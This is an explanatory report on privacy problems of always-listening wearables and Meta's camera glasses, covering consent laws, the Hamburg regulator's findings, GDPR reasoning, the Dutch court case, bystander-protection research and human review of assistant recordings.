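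Software can also try to judge whether a sentence is addressed to the device. People tend to sound different when they speak to machines, and "turn it up" is more likely to be a command than "did you turn it up?" The third clue is the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription, which is usually lower when someone is talking to another person across the room. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues at Amazon, 2018) measured each clue by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts background speech at the same rate as it rejects real requests. This was 10.9% for sound alone, 20.1% for words alone, 9.3% for the recogniser's own signals alone, and 5.2% for all three together.

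Later work used large language models. In *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues at Apple (2024) found that combining sound and text cut the equal error rate by up to 61% compared with sound alone and up to 39% compared with text alone.

An error rate of 5.2% is acceptable for a follow-up question just after a request, which is one of the uses Amazon had in mind, but it would be far too high for all-day use. If people near the device spoke 3,000 sentences that were not meant for it, it would treat 156 of them as requests. A stricter threshold would mean more missed requests, as with wake words. With either threshold, the software has to analyse every sentence to reject most of them, so the method limits what an assistant acts on but not the speech it processes. The method doesn't help with Bee, because Bee is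 meant to capture conversations that aren't addressed to it.

### Whose consent the law requires

U.S. federal wiretap law lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant consents, unless they record it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have the same one-party rule, but about a dozen, including California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent.

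Legislators wrote these rules with a particular call or meeting in mind, so they don't always fit all-day recording well. Suppose the owner of a Bee leaves it clipped to her jacket on a chair and goes out to take a phone call while her son and a neighbour carry on talking. She is no longer a party to their conversation and neither of them has agreed to be recorded, so even the one-party rule doesn't permit the recording, though liability would normally depend on whether she intended it. Limitless tells users to delete such a recording immediately if they can't get consent. A wearer can also pass from a one-party state to an all-party state while recording, for example by taking the train from New York to Pennsylvania.

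The legality of recording also depends heavily on whether the speakers could expect privacy. California protects "confidential" communications, which may not include a loud exchange in a packed restaurant but might include a quiet one at the next table. Amazon advertises that Bee Frontier's two microphones can pick out "what matters" in a crowded restaurant, so better hardware could capture speech that people reasonably thought the noise would cover.

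Further rules apply in the workplace. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to give written notice before they monitor staff electronically (Holland & Knight, 2026), and voice recordings may also fall under biometric privacy laws. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026) also covers limits on how long a business keeps the recorded material and what else it uses it for. An employee wearing their own recording wristband does not count as employer monitoring, at least until the employer starts relying on the notes.

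The lawsuits so far concern AI note-takers, which join video meetings and transcribe them. In August 2025, Justin Brewer of California filed a proposed class action against Otter.ai. He alleged that its note-taker recorded people who had no Otter account and had not consented, and that the company used their words to train its systems. In December 2025, a plaintiff in Illinois accused Fireflies of collecting meeting participants' voiceprints without the written consent that the state's biometric law requires. Both complaints are allegations, and filing them did not settle whether the practice is legal.

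An earlier ruling on customer-service calls, *Ambriz v. Google*, may matter more for wearables. In February 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, which concerned software that Google supplied to other companies' call centres. The judge held that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper because it was *capable* of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Other California judges have asked for evidence of actual use. Under the capability test, Amazon's statement that it can't read Bee transcripts would matter to its legal defence as well as to its customers, because a company that really had no access would look more like the maker of a tape recorder.

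Note-taking bots have one practical advantage over wristbands because they appear in the meeting as participants, and anyone can object to them. Fireflies follows the rules of each video platform. Some platforms require people to approve recording first, while others let them opt out once the bot has joined. When a wristband records an in-person conversation, there is no platform to display a consent prompt.

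### Fifteen people a day

Suppose the owner has ten conversations a day with an average of 1.5 other people in each. If she asks everyone each time, she needs

10 × 1.5 × 365 = 5,475 agreements a year.

Limitless suggests a 43-word script for asking permission to record, which takes about 17 seconds to say. Asking once per conversation and waiting for an answer would take the wearer around 20 hours a year, which is bearable. But if she forgets one time in 20, she records about 270 people a year without asking (counting a person again each time they are recorded).

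Refusals would do more damage to the product. Say half of her conversations are with one other person and half with two. If each person refuses 5% of the time, she has to switch the device off for about 7% of conversations, or 269 a year. If each refuses half the time, she loses 62.5% of them. The higher refusal rate is plausible, as Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents would be comfortable with an always-listening device recording them. More people would probably agree face to face, some of them because they would be embarrassed to refuse a friend who has just explained that she has a terrible memory. Limitless advises its users to give roughly that explanation, under the heading "Lower your own status".

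People mostly talk to the same few others, so standing consent would reduce the number of agreements needed. If four-fifths of the 5,475 agreements involve 20 family members, friends and colleagues, and each gives standing consent, the total drops to 20 plus 1,095, which still leaves three people a day to ask. Standing consent also becomes outdated, because a son who agreed in March was probably not thinking of the argument he would have with his mother in October.

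Zhu and Callison-Burch list consent among several people as an open problem. They find that some systems record only if everyone agrees, while others record by default on the assumption that anyone who objects will stay away. The possible substitutes for asking each person fall between these two approaches.

### A light, or text without sound

Most wearables rely on a light to show that they are recording. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports an objection from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, that Bee's light and consent prompt reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Amazon answered that Bee shuts off automatically and reminds users to ask permission. Both measures also depend on the wearer, so Amazon's answer rather supports Williams's point.

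Limitless concedes that its light "is not enough". People may not see it or know what it means, and an unlit device isn't reassuring either. Owners of Fieldy, another wearable recorder, can switch off the recording light in the settings, according to Fieldy's *LED System Manual*. Because such products exist, someone who sees an unlit pendant can't tell whether it is recording unless she knows the model.

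Spoken or written notice works better. A host could mention the recorder in an invitation, and in Massachusetts, where the law forbids *secret* recording, clear notice may well be enough to comply. But guests can then only accept being recorded or go home, and notice doesn't help a shop assistant, who can't leave.

Bee instead deletes the audio and keeps a transcript. If a neighbour cries while talking about her divorce, nobody can later play the recording to a third person, clone her voice or take a voiceprint from it. But the transcript still contains the facts of her divorce, in a form that is easier to search. Wiretap laws generally cover the capture of speech, so recording someone without consent may still be illegal even if the audio is deleted a second later. The law firm Holland & Knight also warns that a meeting that once left no record may now produce a transcript, a summary, a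 list of action items and an AI analysis. Each could be open to discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

Without audio, there is also no way to settle what someone said. If Bee attributes a line from a television drama to a neighbour, she has no recording to prove it wrong.

### Recording only the owner

*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CONCORD, a system that keeps only its owner's speech and queries other people's assistants for whatever is missing. CONCORD is the most developed attempt to keep an always-listening assistant useful without recording everyone around it.

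Suppose a neighbour asks the owner of a wearable, "Can you drive me to the clinic at eight on Thursday?" and she replies, "Sure, I'll take you there." A program on her phone compares each two-second stretch of sound with her voice and keeps only her sentence. A language model tries to work out where "there" is from her location, her calendar and what she said earlier. If it can't, it marks the place and the time as gaps, and her assistant asks the neighbour's assistant to fill them.

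The neighbour's assistant decides whether to answer. It infers how close the two women are from the way they talk (first names, titles, references only friends would understand) and rates how sensitive the information is.

| Inferred relationship | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Share | Share | Share |
| Social | Share | Ask the user first | Withhold |
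| Professional | Ask the user first | Withhold | Withhold |

A fixed rule blocks the sharing of items such as bank credentials and government IDs with anyone who is not an intimate. If the speaker is deliberately vague ("I had some personal stuff"), the assistant treats the subject as more sensitive.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the voice check on 2,612 minutes of speech from YouTube videos. The check wrongly accepted another speaker in 0.8% of segments. They report a true positive rate of 99.2%, but also that the check missed about 12% of the owner's speech. Both figures can't be right at one setting, because the true positive rate and the miss rate should add up to 100%. The 99.2% is probably the share of other people's speech that the check rejected, since it equals 100% minus the 0.8% wrongly accepted. If so, the system loses roughly one in eight of its owner's segments.

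The segments start every 1.5 seconds, so two hours of other people talking in a day would produce 4,800 of them. Even at 0.8%, the system would keep about 38 of these two-second segments, or around a minute of other people's speech. That is still a large improvement on keeping all two hours.

For the other tests, the researchers had a language model write about 5,700 two-person dialogues covering nine relationships, such as doctor and patient, housemates, and lawyer and client. CONCORD found 91.4% of the gaps, compared with 46.2% for the same kind of model with a plain prompt. It classified the relationship correctly 96.4% of the time, barely better than the plain prompt's 95%, and nearly all its mistakes were on the cautious side. It withheld information in 97% of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. The best competing method withheld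 almost as reliably, at 94%, but shared in only 12% of the appropriate cases, so CONCORD's main gain was in usefulness.

These results are good, but the test material was easy. The model that wrote the dialogues was told to include at least 15 vague references and eight gaps in each, so the gaps were the kind the system looks for. Three students checked a sample of 500 and mostly agreed with the labels. The dialogue tests used clean text, without the one in eight segments that the voice check would have dropped, and none included a third speaker or overlapping speech. Srivastava and colleagues call their evaluation exploratory and leave group conversation to future work.

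Even a perfect voice check would leave several privacy problems. People repeat what they hear, so if the owner asks a neighbour, "So the biopsy is on Thursday, and you haven't told your son?", her own words reveal the neighbour's private information. The microphone also has to pick up everyone's speech before the software can discard any of it. The voice check runs on the phone, but the later steps used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that runs on servers, so the owner's half of every conversation leaves her device.

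The design also requires the neighbour to have an assistant that records her. If she has none, the gaps remain, and people who dislike being recorded would feel some pressure to get a recorder themselves. If she has one, it will get some decisions wrong. With 20 sensitive questions a week, a 3% failure rate means about 31 improper disclosures a year. The top row of the table shows a worse problem, which occurs even when the assistant makes no errors. An assistant that classes a couple as intimate will share even highly sensitive information without asking. It could class a controlling husband and his wife this way, because he talks to her in the same first names and half-finished sentences as a kind husband would.

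### Taking the device off

*The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) presents an alternative to continuous recording, an assistant with a microphone and a camera that sits behind the ear like a pencil. The user puts it on for a task, presses it to ask a question or take a photo, and takes it off when the task is done. Six people tried it for 12 to 30 minutes while reading or working at a whiteboard. They were often unsure when a session had begun, and some felt that it started only when they pressed the device, but they all knew when it had ended because taking the device off felt final.

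The participants liked having control, but they were uncomfortable using the Pen around others and wanted it to do more without being asked. Tussa and Heredia suggest that this kind of occasional use could suit people with visual impairments, who might wear it to shop or find their way and then put it in a pocket. The study was very small, with six participants and no bystanders. Still, wearing a recorder for one lecture and putting it away before lunch would cut the owner's 5,475 agreements to a few hundred, though she would have no record of what she promised the neighbour over lunch.

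## The Hamburg regulator's examination of Meta's glasses

Meta's camera glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and the wearer can film without raising a phone. People in front of the wearer depend almost entirely on a small white light in the frame to know they are being filmed. In a 53-page report of September 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta's services in Germany, examined how well that light works and what European law requires of the wearer.

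The investigators found that bystanders often can't see the light. They also concluded that wearers will "generally" have no right to record people outside their close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). The same examination produced the reassuring result on false activations, so the authority also credited Meta where the glasses performed well.

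### What the investigators could and couldn't read

The team took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, released in 2023, and also assessed the light on the second generation. PPC Land reports that the older pair contained a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, a Qualcomm processor and 32 gigabytes of storage. The team couldn't read the storage chip because they couldn't reach any contact points and standard chip adapters didn't work. They therefore couldn't check directly what the glasses themselves store.

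The investigators learned more from the Meta AI app that connects to the glasses. They ran it on an Android phone and intercepted its traffic, but encryption hid most of what it sent to Meta, and they could decrypt only one diagnostic channel. Each time the app synchronised, it sent Meta the device model, details of the operating system and a persistent identifier, a number that lets a company recognise the same device again. The investigators also searched the app's files on the phone and, in March and April 2026, used Meta's data access tool to request what the company held on their test account. The files included the text of answers Meta AI had read aloud to the wearer, and empty database tables whose names suggested face recognition. They also found that deleting the chat history did not remove a second log of voice requests.

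The investigators therefore had good evidence about the light and the app, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a picture after it leaves the phone, because there they had to rely mostly on Meta's documents and the data it chose to export. A bystander has far less evidence, since she has no account to query and cannot find out whether Meta's software has processed her face or a contractor reviewing footage has seen it.

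### When the light comes on

The light's behavior depends on the model and on what the wearer is doing. The table combines Hamburg's findings with Meta's description of photo capture on its glasses.

| What the wearer does | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about one second | Brief blink, according to Meta |
| Films a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
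| Asks Meta AI about the surroundings | Glows dimly | Stays off |

The newer light is somewhat easier to notice during a video, because the contrast between off and bright is greater. It is worse in the last row, because people nearby get no signal when a wearer asks the second-generation glasses to translate a menu or name a building. To answer, the glasses take a photo and send it to Meta's servers for the AI to analyse, according to *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*, an article by The Firewall, a Dutch foundation that is suing Meta.

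This is apparently how Meta meant the light to work. Meta's *A light you can’t miss* describes it as a signal that the glasses are capturing content "for your gallery", meaning photos and videos that the wearer keeps. A picture of a menu taken for the AI doesn't go in the gallery. The distinction makes sense to the wearer, but a diner at the next table would probably care more that a picture containing her face had gone to Meta. Apple's HomeView also uses its camera with the light off, but Apple says those images never leave an isolated part of the device.

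The investigators found that even when the light is on, it is essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to someone standing close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the frame. This is unsurprising, because a small lamp sends about one twenty-fifth as much light to an eye five metres away as to one a metre away, and direct sunlight can be several hundred times brighter than living-room lighting.

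A photo also gives people very little time to notice the light. Suppose a passenger on a train looks towards the wearer's face for one second in every ten. A one-second flash would overlap with one of those glances only about 20% of the time, even in perfect lighting. During a 30-second video she would look over three times, but she would still have to know what the blinking meant.

Meta's glasses disable the camera when they detect that somebody has covered the light, but the investigators found gaps in this protection. Meta then announced an update in July 2026 that shuts off the camera on second-generation glasses if they detect tampering with the light or damage to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). A later update stops a video if the wearer covers the light during filming. Meta also says that several businesses offering to tamper with the light have shut down, according to Android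 Central's *Meta just closed another loophole that could let its smart glasses record*. An independent test found that the fix for covering the light works, according to TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*.

These updates deal with wearers who want to hide the light, but not with Hamburg's main complaint, which was that people can't see the light even when it is working and uncovered. Making the second-generation light come on when the wearer asks the AI a question would presumably take only another update, since the same light already works for videos. Making it visible in sunlight may need new hardware. Meta has changed the hardware before, enlarging the light's diameter after the Irish data protection authority criticised the light on the 2021 predecessor.

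### Two German authorities and one light

Germany bans devices that look like everyday objects and are both suited to and intended for secretly recording sound or images. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal telecommunications regulator, enforces the ban and can take such products off the market. It did so in 2017 with Cayla, an internet-connected doll that it classed as a surveillance device. Breaking the ban is also a crime, punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison, according to Notebookcheck.

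The Bundesnetzagentur has decided it currently has no grounds to ban Meta's glasses. It told the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV that it had looked at several Ray-Ban Meta models at different distances and in different lighting. It concluded that a bystander could clearly recognise that a wearer was recording, even from five metres away. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the agency refused to show CORRECTIV its inspection records and had no plans to publish them.

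Hamburg's evidence has a similar weakness. Nicolaus (2026) notes in a later article, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, that the authority's report doesn't give the distances and angles at which the investigators tested the light. Both authorities could be honestly describing what they saw, one perhaps mostly indoors and the other on a bright street, but nobody outside the authorities can tell.

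Hamburg's finding is more plausible for everyday life. The Bundesnetzagentur's inspectors presumably knew to look for a recording light and where to find it, unlike a person walking past. Thomas Schwenke, a data protection lawyer who disagreed with the agency, posted a video of himself recording with the glasses. Many viewers replied that they could hardly see the light, and one complained, in one of the most popular comments, that it was hard to see even when looking for it. These replies are weak evidence, because people who comment on such a video are a poor sample and a light looks different on video.

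The two authorities also answered different legal questions. The Bundesnetzagentur had to decide whether the glasses are a disguised recording device, and a light that people can recognise under some reasonable conditions counts heavily against that. Hamburg had to decide whether a person in the picture receives enough information to agree to being recorded, which requires much more. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said he could follow the Bundesnetzagentur's decision in the abstract but could have imagined a different result.

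HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, rejects the agency's interpretation of the ban. In August 2026 it filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several eyewear retailers. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer and for binding design rules to prevent secret filming. It argues that the glasses are almost impossible to tell from the camera-free Wayfarer, one of the best-selling sunglasses ever made. The complaint is weakest on the word "intended", because Meta can reply that a company hardly intends secret recording if it adds a light, blocks the camera when someone covers the light and sends out updates against tampering. Meta would find it harder to defend the second generation's silent AI questions in this way.

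*Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that federal politicians have also criticized the agency's decision. Women have allegedly been secretly filmed with smart glasses beside the Alster lake in Hamburg and at the Oktoberfest in Munich, and such clips end up on Instagram, Facebook or TikTok.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, surveyed 2,128 people, and 67% saw a privacy risk in smart glasses. The sample is large enough to show that concern is widespread, but the CNIL asked about risk, not whether people notice the light. Researchers could test that with a simple study in which someone wears the glasses in a café, on a train and in a sunny park, films consenting volunteers who believe the study is about something else, and then asks them what they noticed. Even 50 people at each of three distances would be more informative than two official inspections with unpublished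 conditions.

### What the wearer needs under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable people. Suppose a woman wearing the glasses on a train asks Meta AI to translate a poster with a man standing beside it. The picture shows his face, so it is personal data about him. Even without his face, a name badge or distinctive clothing could be enough to identify him. She could also identify him by discussing him by name with the assistant.

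She might then rely on the household exemption, which leaves purely personal or family activities outside the GDPR. Without it, anyone who kept an address book or filmed a child's birthday would need a legal basis. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted the exemption narrowly, and Hamburg's investigators relied on three rulings in which the court found that it didn't apply. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a woman had put details about fellow parish volunteers on a website. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man's home security camera also covered the public street. In *Buivids* (2019), a man had filmed police officers in their station and posted the video on YouTube.

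The investigators reason that a person wearing the glasses in public is closer to someone with a body camera than to a grandparent at a party, because she can record strangers covertly and cause them foreseeable harm. If the exemption does not cover her, she becomes a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. She then needs one of the regulation's legal bases, and two might apply.

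The first is the man's consent. PPC Land reports that in a 2025 case about body cameras on Swedish public transport, the Court of Justice held that the operator had to identify itself and explain its purpose to passengers while it was filming them, not afterwards. Hamburg concluded that a light can't convey those facts, even to someone who sees it. The woman would have to tell the man first, aloud or on a sign she wears, that his picture may go to Meta AI. Reuter quotes the authority suggesting pictograms or a spoken announcement. Either would work with one man beside a poster, but would hardly work in a full carriage.

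The other possibility is legitimate interest, which has a three-part test:

1. The wearer must have a genuine interest.
2. The recording must be necessary for it.
3. The interests and reasonable expectations of the person in the picture must not outweigh hers.

A wearer who photographs a poster because she wants to read it has a genuine interest, even if a man is in the picture. But the picture may not be necessary if she could wait until he moves or photograph only the text with a phone. His interests then outweigh hers, because he doesn't know about the picture and can't object to it. The Hamburg regulator expects the bystander's interests to prevail in the large majority of everyday situations unless the wearer makes people aware of what she is doing.

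The authority makes an exception for people with visual impairments. The glasses can help them identify objects, find their way and take part in social life, so their interest in using the glasses and their need for them are much stronger. Others can often recognise them by a cane, a guide dog's harness or an armband. Their interest could therefore outweigh a bystander's, but the authority insists that each case be judged separately. The exception matters in practice because Meta gave 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026. However, a bystander who sees the cane and realises that the wearer can't see well still won't know when the glasses have taken a picture.

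Hamburg's argument is strong when a wearer publishes her videos but more open to dispute when she keeps them. Tourists have always filmed strangers in city squares and shown the videos to their families, and European authorities have mostly left them alone. A Meta executive raised this objection in the newspaper *De Telegraaf*, asking whether people don't film with their phones too, according to a headline reproduced on The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril*. Hamburg's answer is that people can see a raised phone and turn away. That is a good reason to treat glasses and phones differently, though it doesn't cover filming with a phone held at waist height.

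The rules for wearers are also hard to enforce, because the Hamburg regulator can't inspect every wearer's phone and people who never learn they were photographed won't complain. The rules may have the most effect by giving others, such as employers, schools and venues, a reason to ask people to take the glasses off.

### When a recording trains Meta's AI

Since 2025 Meta has used Europeans' conversations with its assistant to train its AI models unless they object. If the woman on the train hasn't objected, Meta can train on her question and the data that goes with it. The Hamburg regulator holds that she then loses the household exemption, even for uses that would otherwise be private, because the data serves Meta's model development as well as her own purposes.

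She and Meta also become joint controllers, so they share responsibility under the GDPR and each needs a legal basis. Her legal position therefore depends partly on a setting in an app she may never have opened, and if she leaves that setting unchanged, she shares responsibility for what Meta does with a stranger's face.

Neither consent nor legitimate interest works well as a legal basis for training on bystanders' data. The man by the poster can't consent to training he doesn't know about. Legitimate interest fails because he has no relationship with Meta, gave it nothing, and has no realistic chance to object in time. Meta does let people without accounts object, but PPC Land reports that the procedure is much more cumbersome than the wearer's and doesn't apply to data Meta has already used. The investigators also note, citing a 2024 opinion by European regulators, that a model can retain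 personal data from its training and sometimes reproduce it, so deleting the original picture would not necessarily undo the harm.

A year earlier, in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne had held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Hamburg's investigators say that case was different because those users had registered with Meta, deliberately published their posts, and received notices and a way to opt out. None of this applied to the man on the train. Only 7% of Meta's German users wanted the company to train AI on their data, according to a 2025 survey that PPC Land covered, and people outside the platform have less reason to expect their data to be used this way.

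In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission suggested writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. This would make it easier for Meta to pass the first part of the test. The company would still have to weigh the interests of the people in the data, and the proposal adds an unconditional right to object. That right could be valuable to a Facebook user but would do little for someone who doesn't know she is in a stranger's photograph, so Hamburg's reasoning about bystanders could largely survive the change.

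### What makers may not leave to wearers

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), dated 13 October, five weeks after Hamburg's report. The statement is shorter and more cautious than the report, and the board describes its contents as preliminary reflections. The statement also puts more of the responsibility on the companies.

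The board is slightly more lenient toward wearers than the Hamburg regulator is. It agrees that the household exemption is narrow and no longer applies when someone posts a video publicly or uses the glasses for work. But it considers sharing a picture with only a friend or relative, and personal translation in a private context, to be exempt. A tourist who shows her sister a video of a crowded square might therefore be exempt, whereas the Hamburg regulator would probably consider the filming unlawful. The board leaves such cases to individual assessment, so national courts will have to settle them.

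Even when a wearer is entirely exempt from the GDPR, the exemption doesn't extend to the company. If Meta analyses an image with other people in it to answer a question about the surroundings, it may be a controller. In that case, the board writes, companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their obligations, including the duty to be transparent towards the people in the image.

When someone uses the second-generation glasses to translate a menu, the light stays off, and she may have no legal duty to tell the people at the next table. If Meta is a controller, it does have a duty to inform them, and asking wearers in its terms to be considerate won't fulfil it. The most obvious way to comply would be a light or sound that comes on whenever an image leaves the glasses. The board doesn't prescribe one, and its statement can't compel Meta to do anything. A regulator would have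 to apply it in an actual case.

The board also recognises that people may object to the mere possibility of being filmed, and may become more guarded in front of the glasses even when the camera is off. Better lights might not fully remove this harm, but a reliable light would help, because people could then tell from an unlit light that they weren't being filmed. At present they can't, at least outdoors or with the second-generation glasses.

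### The case in Amsterdam

A Dutch court may be the first to decide on a sales ban. The consumer association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, sued Meta in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. They want privacy measures and want the glasses off the market for as long as people can film secretly with them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor de rechter* (2026). The Amsterdam court heard the case on 26 November 2026 and is expected to rule in December, with 10 December the likely date according to The Firewall's timeline.

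The groups argue that the light isn't always visible and that people can be filmed in intimate situations without knowing. In one local example, a man was caught filming women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam in 2025. Several music venues have since banned the glasses, according to *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

Meta told the court that it didn't design the glasses for secret filming and can't be responsible for people who misuse them, since anyone determined enough can misuse any product. According to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026), the company's lawyers added that a ban would achieve nothing because many other companies sell camera glasses, and would punish the "overwhelming majority" of owners, who have legitimate reasons for buying them. They also argued that politicians or regulators should decide whether to impose a ban.

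Meta is right that other companies would fill some of the gap, although a ruling against the best-known brand would put pressure on them too. Meta's argument about misuse is less convincing. It applies to the man in Rotterdam, but the Hamburg regulator's most damaging finding concerns people who use the glasses as Meta intends, by asking the assistant what is in front of them.

The two sides also disagree about what reaches Meta's servers in those cases. Meta's lawyers told the court that the glasses cover faces with a grey oval before sending an image, and that the assistant doesn't identify people or describe their facial features. The Firewall then published a test in which its staff looked through the glasses at photographs of Donald Trump, Tim Cook, Mark Rutte and Mark Zuckerberg and asked who they were seeing. Meta AI named the men, but couldn't when the staff gave it the same pictures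 with grey ovals pasted over the faces. This suggests that at least some faces reach the servers uncovered. It doesn't show that the assistant could name an unknown woman on a train, because any large model has been trained on thousands of pictures of Trump. The Firewall is also a party to the case, so a regulator should repeat the test with ordinary people standing in front of the glasses.

The Firewall overstates the EU's ban on AI that recognises emotions. It raises the ban because Meta AI told The Firewall's staff that a person in a photo looked happy, but the AI Act provision it quotes covers only workplaces and education.

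Dutch officials have so far discouraged the glasses without banning them. The national privacy authority warned in September that wearers may not share images unless everyone in them has agreed. In November it advised consumers not to buy the glasses and urged cafés and festivals to exclude them in their house rules. It doesn't consider a general ban the solution, and the cabinet saw no reason for one either. House rules help bystanders because a guard at the door can ask everyone to put their glasses away, so people inside don't have to look for a tiny light on every face. But they don't help on a beach or a street, where nobody controls the entrance, and a visitor who needs her glasses to see can't leave them in a locker.

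### Letting the bystander send the signal

All the measures described so far depend on the wearer, the maker or the owner of a building. With BLINDSPOT, a research system for devices with cameras, a bystander can instead signal to the device that she doesn't want to appear in the picture, and software on the device then hides her face. She doesn't have to register her face with anyone beforehand.

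The researchers compared three signals that a person could use to be removed from a picture. The first is a particular hand gesture, which needs no equipment. The second is a light the person carries, which flickers in a coded pattern too fast to bother people but readable by a camera. The third comes from a portable device with ultra-wideband radio, a short-range technology that measures distance and direction precisely. In each case the software checks that the signal comes from the same place as the face in the image. Without this check, one person could have someone else removed, as a protester might do to stop others from filming a police officer.

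The team built the system on an ordinary smartphone and tested it at different distances, in different lighting and with people moving. The results suggest that the idea is technically feasible, though each signal has its own trade-off. A gesture is free but requires a clear view of the person's hand. Radio doesn't need good light, but the person must carry a compatible device that is switched on.

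She can make the gesture only if she knows a camera is pointing at her, which brings back the problem of the light. The coded light and the radio avoid this because they could broadcast her refusal all day. But she would need a device to protect her privacy, and anyone without one, including most children, would appear in the picture by default. European law generally works the other way round, because silence doesn't count as consent.

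The camera's software also has to process a bystander's image before it can hide her face, much as CONCORD has to process a neighbour's voice before discarding it. Hiding her face doesn't affect what the five microphones pick up. Above all, BLINDSPOT depends on the maker to install it and prevent the wearer from turning it off. A man who buys camera glasses to film women at a festival would choose a pair without it, so it would mostly protect people from wearers who meant no harm. That could still be worthwhile if regulators required every maker to adopt the signals as a standard. Meta could then honour a stranger's refusal before a picture of her left the glasses, even when the wearer had only asked for help with a menu.

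## People who reviewed the recordings

After a picture or sound clip leaves a device, the maker's employees or contractors may look at it or listen to it. This human review was routine for years before most owners learned of it in 2019, when reviewers told journalists what they had heard through smart speakers and phones. In 2026, workers in Nairobi described what they had seen through Meta's glasses.

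### Why companies use human reviewers

A company can't tell from its logs alone how often its assistant misunderstands people. If the owner of a speaker says "tell the plumber Thursday works" and the software writes "tell the plumber Thursday walks", the log contains an ordinary-looking sentence and nothing marks it as wrong. Someone has to listen to the clip and type what she said. Engineers can then calculate the word error rate:

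word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*N* is the number of words in the human transcript, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted. One substitution in five words gives an error rate of 20%.

Measuring quality takes fewer clips than one might expect. Suppose an assistant gets about 5% of requests wrong. To estimate that share to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the company needs a random sample of

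1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 7,300 requests.

Training a speech model takes many recordings paired with correct text, including recordings of children, people with regional accents and kitchens with a dishwasher running. *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) presents human reviewers as necessary for AI to improve.

The Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that Google passed clips to contractors, who corrected an automatic transcript, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote out every cough. Subcontractors who review queries from Meta's camera glasses see a picture as well as the question, and they rate whether the assistant's answer was useful or accurate, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*.

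VRT also reported that Google selected commands that were hard for its software to interpret. That is sensible for training, but it probably sends reviewers a disproportionate number of false activations, since fragments of private conversation are hard to interpret as commands.

### What reviewers heard in 2019

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people were listening to Alexa recordings for Amazon. They included contractors and Amazon employees in places from Boston to Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*. Two workers in Bucharest said a reviewer could handle up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, Digital Trends reported.

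Most clips were mundane. But Gizmodo Australia reported that reviewers also heard a child screaming for help and what they believed was a sexual assault, and that Amazon told workers in Romania it wasn't the company's job to intervene. Reviewers shared clips in internal chat rooms when they needed help with a word, and sometimes because a recording was funny.

In July a Google contractor let VRT's journalists hear more than 1,000 clips. Nobody had said "Okay Google" in 153 of them, which included bedroom conversations, arguments and business calls. The evidence is unusually strong because the journalists used addresses and other details in the clips to find some of the speakers and played them the recordings. One couple recognised their son and grandchild.

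Later that month *The Guardian* published a whistleblower's account of Siri "grading", Apple's name for human review. Reviewers had heard business deals, sex, apparent crimes and doctors talking to patients. The whistleblower considered the Apple Watch and the HomePod especially prone to accidental activation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). By August, *How Amazon, Apple, Google, and Microsoft Created an Eavesdropping Explosion* (Vanian and Pressman, 2019) also covered Microsoft.

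| | Amazon | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that people reviewed, according to the company | Extremely small, with no figure | About 0.2% | Less than 1% of daily Siri activations |
| Accidental recordings | Up to 100 per reviewer per day | 153 of more than 1,000 clips | Regular, with no count |
| Data that reviewers saw with a clip | First name, account number, device serial number | A serial number in place of the user's name | For some clips, location, contacts and app data, but no Apple ID |

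The companies emphasised how small these shares were. For a regular user, though, a small share adds up. If a company picks clips at random with probability *p*, and a household produces *n* recordings a year, the chance that someone hears at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

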